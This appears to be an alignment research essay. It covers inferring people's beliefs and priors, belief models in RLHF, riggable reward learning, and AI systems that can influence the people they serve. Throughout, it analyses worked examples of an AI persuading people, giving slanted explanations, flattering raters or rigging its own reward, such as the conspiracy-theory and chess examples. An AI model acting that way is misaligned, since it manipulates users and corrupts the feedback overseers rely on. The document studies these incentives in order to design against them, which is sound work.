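Suppose we set aside incoherence and arguments, and consider a perfectly rational person whose beliefs never need correcting. Their choices would still not reveal a unique prior. *Policy Alignment* traces this result to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, whose decision theory ranks propositions by how much the person would like them to be true. Let P(X) be the probability of a proposition X, and let V(X) be the expected utility if X is true. We can replace both with

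$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\bigl(cV(X)+d\bigr), \qquad V'(X) = \frac{aV(X)+b}{cV(X)+d}$$

and every proposition will keep its place in the ranking. The constants must satisfy three conditions: ad − bc is positive, cV(X) + d is positive for every X that has a positive probability, and cV(X) + d equals 1 when X is certain to be true. The last condition makes the new probabilities add up to one. The ranking survives because V′ rises whenever V does.

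Take two equally likely outcomes, one worth 1 and the other worth −1, and set a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 1/2.

| Outcome | Original probability | Original utility | New probability | New utility | Probability × utility, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

We could describe a person as thinking a good and a bad outcome equally likely, or as thinking the good one more likely but minding the bad one more. In both descriptions, not knowing which outcome will happen has an expected utility of 0, which ranks below the good outcome and above the bad one. The person's choices between propositions could not show which description is right, even if we also knew what they would choose in situations that never arise.

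Demski gives the example of an agent that cares only about love and ignores all evidence that love isn't real. The agent may think a loveless universe is almost impossible, or it may not care what happens in one. If an AI is only meant to act as the agent would like, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. It does matter if the AI is meant to correct the agent's beliefs, because the agent is probably mistaken under the first explanation but not under the second.

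A commenter proposed telling probabilities and utilities apart by their response to evidence, since new information changes probabilities but shouldn't change an ideal agent's utilities. But both descriptions in the table pass this test. If the person learns something, we can condition either description's probabilities on it and leave its utilities unchanged, and the two descriptions will still rank every proposition in the same order.

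This is more of a problem for a value learner, which combines the person's utilities with the AI's own probabilities, than for a policy-aligned AI, which can use either matching pair of probabilities and utilities. Suppose a value learner thinks a plan has a 60 percent chance of the good outcome and a 40 percent chance of the bad one, and the alternative is worth 0 in both descriptions. With utilities of 1 and −1, the plan is worth 0.2, so the AI goes ahead. With utilities of 2/3 and −2, the plan is worth −0.4, so the AI doesn't.

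An AI can make the same mistake when it updates on the human prior. If it replaces P2 with P1 but keeps utilities it inferred by assuming that people held P2, it may act on a combination that nobody holds. Demski's argument with two candidates avoids this by assuming that the designers already know the correct utility function. Fixing the utilities removes the freedom to change the probabilities, if there are at least three different levels of utility. But this is a large assumption, since Demski himself doubts that a "true human utility function" makes sense apart from a person's probabilities.

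The result applies only to what we can infer from preferences. People also say how likely they think things are, and an AI could treat those statements as separate evidence. Joyce (1999) similarly proves a theorem in Bolker's style for a theory that takes probability as basic alongside preference, instead of deriving it from preference. The AI would then need a reason to trust the statements, which is hard to find when the same person answers both 8 and 15 percent for the same event.

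Real people are harder to interpret because they also make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong has shown that an observer can attribute any values to a person by assuming the right kind of irrationality. Someone who always loses at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably help. Demski nevertheless understands Armstrong to be optimistic that we have enough other information about people to infer their values. To infer a human prior, an AI will need such information too.

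### Inferring beliefs from feedback

Recent research on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has begun to separate people's beliefs from their values in practice. In RLHF, people compare samples of an AI's behavior and the AI learns from their preferences. The two studies below examine people's beliefs about AI behavior, which would be only a small part of a complete human prior.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether beliefs about an agent's abilities change the preferences people give. (The journal version appeared in 2026.) Many RLHF methods assume that people judge a clip by what happens in it. Another model assumes that they judge each action by how well a perfect agent could do after taking it. The researchers propose that people judge actions by what they expect this particular agent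 to do next. If A₁ and A₂ are the total advantages of the actions in two clips, calculated from the person's beliefs about the agent, the probability of preferring the first is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha A_1}}{e^{\alpha A_1}+e^{\alpha A_2}}$$

where a higher α means more consistent choices.

In a test of this idea, people watched 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, and both cars in a pair followed the same route. One drove faster, in a way that could end badly if it made an error, while the other took more time and left more room for error. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video.

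Of the 259 people who took part, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of these to leave 46 in each of the three groups. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. The three groups differed overall (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes would be 31 percentage points more likely to have the more cautious average than the less cautious one.

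Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crashes and 0.847 for the good driving). The experiment is therefore good evidence that two opposite videos can make preferences diverge, but weaker evidence about the effect of either video alone. It also relies on the videos having changed beliefs about the car, rather than making people more nervous about driving in general. People's written comments on the skills the car should learn give some support to this, since GPT-4 rated them lower for safety in the group that had seen the crashes.

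The two groups probably didn't differ in values, because people were assigned to them at random, but an AI that ignored beliefs might conclude that one group cared more about safety. The groups needn't have had different priors either, since people who start with the same prior will reach different beliefs after seeing different videos. An AI looking for the human prior would therefore have to work backwards from people's present beliefs to the ones they had before seeing the evidence.

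Dandekar and colleagues also asked which beliefs would be best for people to have, meaning those that lead to the best-performing agent after training. They tested this with simulated labelers and an agent that walked across a grid with cliffs, varying how often the agent moved at random. Accurate beliefs were usually best, but not always. When the agent never moved at random, labels from someone who correctly expected this led to an average score of 7.92, against 3.47 from someone who expected random moves half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, labels from someone who expected this led to a better score than labels from someone who expected no random moves, −7.36 against −8.45. But when the agent moved at random 10 percent of the time, labels from someone who expected no random moves led to a score of 3.11, against 1.47 from someone who expected the correct rate.

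Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask what an AI can learn about people's values when they misunderstand what it has done. They propose modeling the evaluators' beliefs and using that model to interpret the feedback. In an invented example, an evaluator gives a cleaning robot *a* points for each clean room and *b* points for each broken vase, where *b* may be negative. The robot cleans two rooms and breaks a vase out of sight, and the evaluator, who doesn't know about the vase, gives it 20 points. A robot that assumes the evaluator saw everything may conclude that people don't mind broken vases, while one that knows what the evaluator believed will conclude only that *a* is 10.

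The next day the robot cleans two rooms again, the evaluator hears a crash, and the score is −5. The crash lowered the score by 25 points. If the robot knows that the evaluator thought there was an even chance of a broken vase, it can work out that b is −50. Otherwise, b could also be −25 if the evaluator was certain the vase was broken, or −250 if the evaluator thought the chance was 10 percent. A belief model resolves the ambiguity because it supplies the probability separately.

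It would not have helped on the first day because the evaluator never considered broken vases, so no value of b would have changed the score. In general, feedback and a correct belief model identify people's values if any two sets of values that would produce the same feedback also agree on how good the AI's actual behavior is. Otherwise, some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback the AI collects.

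Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build a belief model, which mimics what evaluators believe, from the internal representations of adapted foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data). Their method might tolerate some error in the belief model, because they also study "belief model covering", a looser requirement that relies less on getting the beliefs exactly right. A good imitation would give designers who want the human prior the beliefs people hold, including the mistaken ones, but the designers would still have to decide which of those beliefs people endorse.

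## Which choice invites manipulation

An AI that updates its estimate of the human prior may have a reason to manipulate people, depending on which beliefs it is estimating and, in particular, when people hold them. It has to study people to update the estimate, and an AI that can study people can usually influence them too. Designers who worry about this may want to fix the estimate in advance, so that the AI gains nothing by changing anyone's mind.

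### Frozen, fixed and moving targets

Designers could have the AI act forever on a single guess, such as P2. They could instead give it a *fixed target*, the beliefs people held on a set date, such as the day before the AI started running. The AI keeps learning about those beliefs, but nothing it does can change what they were. With a *moving target*, the AI acts on whatever people believe now.

In an invented example, people are equally likely to hold prior P1 or prior P2, and an AI can carry out one of two plans. Plan A is worth 4 if people hold P1, plan B is worth 10 if they hold P2, and otherwise each is worth nothing. The AI can interview people to learn which prior they hold, or it can give a presentation that leaves everyone holding P2. After the presentation, nobody can tell which prior people held before.

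| Design and behavior | Value by the AI's own target | Value by people's original beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen guess of P2: carry out plan B | 10 | 5 |
| Fixed target: interview people and act on the answer | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed target: persuade people of P2, then carry out plan B | 5 | 5 |
| Moving target: interview people and act on the answer | 7 | 7 |
| Moving target: persuade people of P2, then carry out plan B | 10 | 5 |

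Interviewing is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. If an AI with a fixed target gives the presentation, it destroys its own evidence, so it is left with even odds and can do no better than plan B, which is worth 5. An AI with a moving target gets 10 from the presentation, because everyone now holds P2. Judged by the beliefs people started with, the result is no better than if the designers had fixed P2 from the start without interviewing anyone.

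Even a presentation that rarely works can be tempting. Suppose it converts people who hold P1 with probability s and otherwise leaves their beliefs alone, and the AI then acts on whatever they believe. Giving the presentation has an expected value of 7 + 3s by the moving target and 7 − 2s by people's original beliefs. With a 10 percent chance of success, the AI would score 7.3 instead of 7, while people would get 6.8 by their original beliefs.

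The temptation comes from the moving target, not from learning itself. An AI with a fixed target gains 2 by learning, and would give up almost that much to stop anyone from giving the presentation before it finished its interviews. In this example, an AI with a fixed mixture would also act on the answers, so it wouldn't need to change its weights.

An updateless AI still has an incentive to manipulate people if its target changes with their beliefs. If designers score each branch by what people believe at the end of it, persuading people is the policy with the highest expected value, even before the AI has observed anything.

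### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that will take its values from the answer to a question. Its current values may give it a reason not to ask, or to ask in a way that it expects to change the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem formally, for agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history h of actions and observations, and a learning process assigns a probability to each R once the history is complete.

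A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if those probabilities come entirely from what the agent has learned about its environment μ:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

A learning process is uninfluenceable if a formula gives the right reward function for each environment, whatever the agent does. The agent's actions can then help it find out which environment it is in, but they don't affect which reward function is right there. If no such formula exists, the process is influenceable.

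A process is *unriggable* if, at every stage, the reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy π. At the start, this means that the average

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R$$

does not depend on π. If it does depend on π, the process is riggable, and the agent can push it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

The paper's running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask says. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact about the world, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child has an even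 chance of each career whichever parent they ask, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the answer depends on whom the child asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a weaker form. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process, possibly over a larger set of environments, gives the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same best behavior.

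In the example with the two plans, the process is riggable under a moving target, because the AI's expected final weight on P2 is 1/2 if it interviews people and 1 if it persuades them. Under a fixed target, the process is unriggable. The expected weight is 1/2 either way, because interviews move the weight to 0 or 1 with equal probability and persuasion leaves it at 1/2. The process is also uninfluenceable, because the right answer is a fact about the past.

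An unriggable process can still invite manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

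Riggable learning can also make an agent do worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. A child who knows what both parents will say still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father leads to medicine and a reward of 1. Yet asking the father would have scored 1 more by either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

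They also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where they could walk to a parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. The mother's answer counted as correct. In one setup both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent with a riggable process had this information. As long as it didn't ask, it could treat both careers as equally likely, so it went straight for the money. It estimated its reward at 4.9, but the correct reward function gave it −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable process got 0.9. In another setup the parents' answers were independent, and the agent with an influenceable process asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but got 2.45 by the correct reward function, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked the mother.

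These results are about reward functions, so applying them to priors is an inference. The inference seems safe for the two plans, because each candidate assigns a definite value to what the AI does, as a reward function would. But it is less safe for nosy candidates, because the paper's reward functions assign value only to the history that happens.

### Beliefs people would have had

In another of the paper's examples, an agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago has a fixed target. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the reward function itself. The instruction can also refer to what somebody would have written in an hour's time if the agent had never been turned on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what the message would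 otherwise have been.

The equivalent for the human prior would be the beliefs people would have reached without the AI. This target allows for reflection after the AI is built, and the AI still can't change it. But the AI has to estimate events that never happened, which becomes harder as the real world diverges from them. The target would also leave out anything people learned from the AI.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. This is awkward for anyone who sees the human prior as a standard that people are still working out, because they want the AI to respond when people change their minds. That gives the AI an incentive to manipulate people's views.

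### When an AI can change the people it serves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem directly. In its model, the AI's actions affect both the world and a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person may evaluate the same action differently in different states.

In the paper's main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this change at −100, but after it happens he rates it at +100. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment. Influencing him loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it scores higher than leaving him alone if there are at least three steps.

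The paper compares eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI can gain by changing the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections to being influenced count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI may stop the person from changing |
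| Natural shifts | The person's, as they would have changed without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | That of a version the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose the version |
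| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | May permit only doing nothing |

Real-time and final reward are targets that can change, while initial reward is fixed. The natural-shifts objective resembles the third envelope. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective on the list either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

The ParetoUD objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having the AI do nothing. This would rule out showing Bob conspiracy theories, but not persuasion in the two-plan example. If doing nothing is worth 0, people who hold P1 are no worse off with plan B, unless they object to the persuasion itself.

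Giving the AI a shorter horizon doesn't reliably help either. It can make slow forms of influence impossible or not worth the effort, but an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because clickbait earns a reward immediately and loses the user's trust only later. An AI that looks further ahead may avoid it.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model. They argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with AI, so an AI can't simply discover a target that already exists. They would therefore judge an AI by how it affects the way preferences develop. The changes should be ones that people endorse on reflection, with limits on manipulation. This fits the view of the human prior as a standard in progress. But designers still have to say which changes count as manipulation, and if the AI can influence people's answer,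 it has the same incentive to manipulate them.

### Approval and persuasion in practice

Training on human approval can unintentionally give an AI a changing target. Carroll and colleagues compare the standard form of RLHF for language models to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. A model can then persuade them to rate it highly by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. In the driving experiment described earlier, the videos people watched affected their preferences, so an AI that chose the video could partly control its feedback.

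*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) connects misalignment in language models with competition for audiences. What an audience approves of can change, since a model can win approval by suiting the audience or by changing what the audience believes.

How much an AI can gain from a moving target depends on its persuasiveness, the s in 7 + 3s. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes several experiments designed to measure this, in which people in the US, the UK and India interacted with an AI about public policy, finance or health. The researchers recorded changes in people's beliefs and, by attaching real stakes to decisions, changes in their behavior. They distinguished the AI's success at manipulation, which they call efficacy, from its propensity to use manipulative techniques, and examined whether particular techniques went with particular outcomes.

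Designers need to measure both an AI's propensity to manipulate people and its efficacy when it tries. Updating its estimate of the human prior gives an AI a reason to manipulate people, which should raise its propensity, while its efficacy determines how much harm follows. A low propensity in an AI with no stake in what people believe would be weak evidence about an AI that has one.

### What a fixed target leaves open

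Even when the target is fixed, the evidence about it can get worse. Suppose ordinary contact with the AI has shifted people's opinions, so that their answers match their original beliefs only a fraction r of the time. Acting on the answers is then worth 7r. If r is below 5/7, or about 71 percent, the AI does better to ignore the answers and carry out plan B, just as it would if its designers had frozen P2.

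The interviews can also do damage. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that questions help create the preferences they are meant to measure. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

The AI also needs a rule for interpreting what people say and do. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that a prior over preferences is of little use without such a rule, and that finding the rule is almost the whole problem. A careless rule can turn a fixed target into a moving one. For example, the target might be what people believed last year, while the rule accepts anything they say now as a true report of it. The presentation then makes everyone "report" P2, so persuasion scores 10 again.

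Rohin Shah argued that in an *assistance game*, where an AI helps a person whose reward function is fixed but unknown to the AI, the best policy can't rig what the AI learns. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* replies that the AI can still go badly wrong. Suppose it knows that people refuse heroin if asked beforehand but ask for more after they have had some. If it assumes that people always know and express what is good for them, it may conclude that heroin is good for anyone who receives it before being asked. It then has a reason to give people heroin first, even though it has updated correctly given its assumptions.

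The two sides disagree less than this suggests. A reply under the post accepts that such assumptions are probably unsafe and objects only to calling the problem rigging. To learn about the human prior from people's answers, the AI would need to understand how it influences those answers. If it knows that the presentation would make anyone say "P2", it learns nothing when someone does.

Even with perfect evidence, the original beliefs can become outdated. Let q be the probability that people, left to themselves, would have replaced the prior they held on the set date with the other one. An AI that sticks to the set date is then worth 7(1 − q) by the beliefs people would have reached, and one that persuades everyone of P2 is worth 5. The fixed target is better as long as q is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. This probability covers only changes of mind that the original beliefs didn't provide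 for. Letting the target take in new possibilities would lower q, but it would also allow the kind of exploitation that open-minded Alice faced.

### When the original beliefs favor persuasion

Fixing the target removes the AI's reason to change it, but the AI can still have reasons to change people. Suppose the AI finds that people held P2 on the set date but have since come to hold P1 and will block plan B. The plan is still worth 10 by the original beliefs if it goes ahead and nothing if people block it, so the AI has a reason to talk them back into P2. It will refrain only if their earlier selves would have minded the manipulation more than they wanted the plan.

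The same thing happens with Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences. An AI that maximises his initial reward keeps showing him the theories, and if he loses interest, it draws him back in. Asking him again later may not help, because he may say that he likes things as they are.

An AI with a fixed target can even have a reason to change people's original views. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write and keeps him writing, however miserable he is.

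Demski and colleagues hope that their work on trust will eventually apply here. An AI that trusted people in this sense would be content to let them act as they choose, including when they want to change the AI. But an AI that serves people's past beliefs may have little reason to trust their present ones.

### Explaining a plan until people approve

The commenter who raised the lottery ticket under *Policy Alignment* also objected that if the AI could get people to approve a plan they would at first reject by explaining it, the explanation would change the beliefs the AI was supposed to follow. Policy alignment would then become "alignment to a thing that I can manipulate". Another commenter assumed that the AI would judge its actions by a person's present beliefs, not their future ones, since otherwise it could just alter the person to be easily satisfied.

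That assumption answers much of the objection. Take the earlier risky plan (a gain of 100 or a loss of 1,000), which is worth −230 to people who put the chance of failure at 30 percent. Suppose they expect that an honest explanation would win them over 90 percent of the time if the plan would work, and 2 percent of the time if it would fail. By their original beliefs, explaining the plan and going ahead only if they approve is worth

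0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 57.

A slanted explanation that always wins approval carries no information about the plan, so going ahead after it is still worth −230. An AI with a fixed target will therefore explain the plan honestly. With a moving target, the AI evaluates the plan using what people believe afterwards. If the slanted explanation leaves them thinking the chance of failure is 1 percent, that explanation scores 89 and the AI prefers it.

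The 2 percent is people's own estimate of how often a bad plan would win them over, and they may be too confident. If they would give the same figures for the slanted explanation, their original beliefs also value it at 57. An AI that acts on those beliefs then has no reason to prefer the honest version, even if it knows that the slanted one would convince anybody. It will avoid the slanted one only if people would trust the AI's estimate of how easily they can be fooled more than their own.
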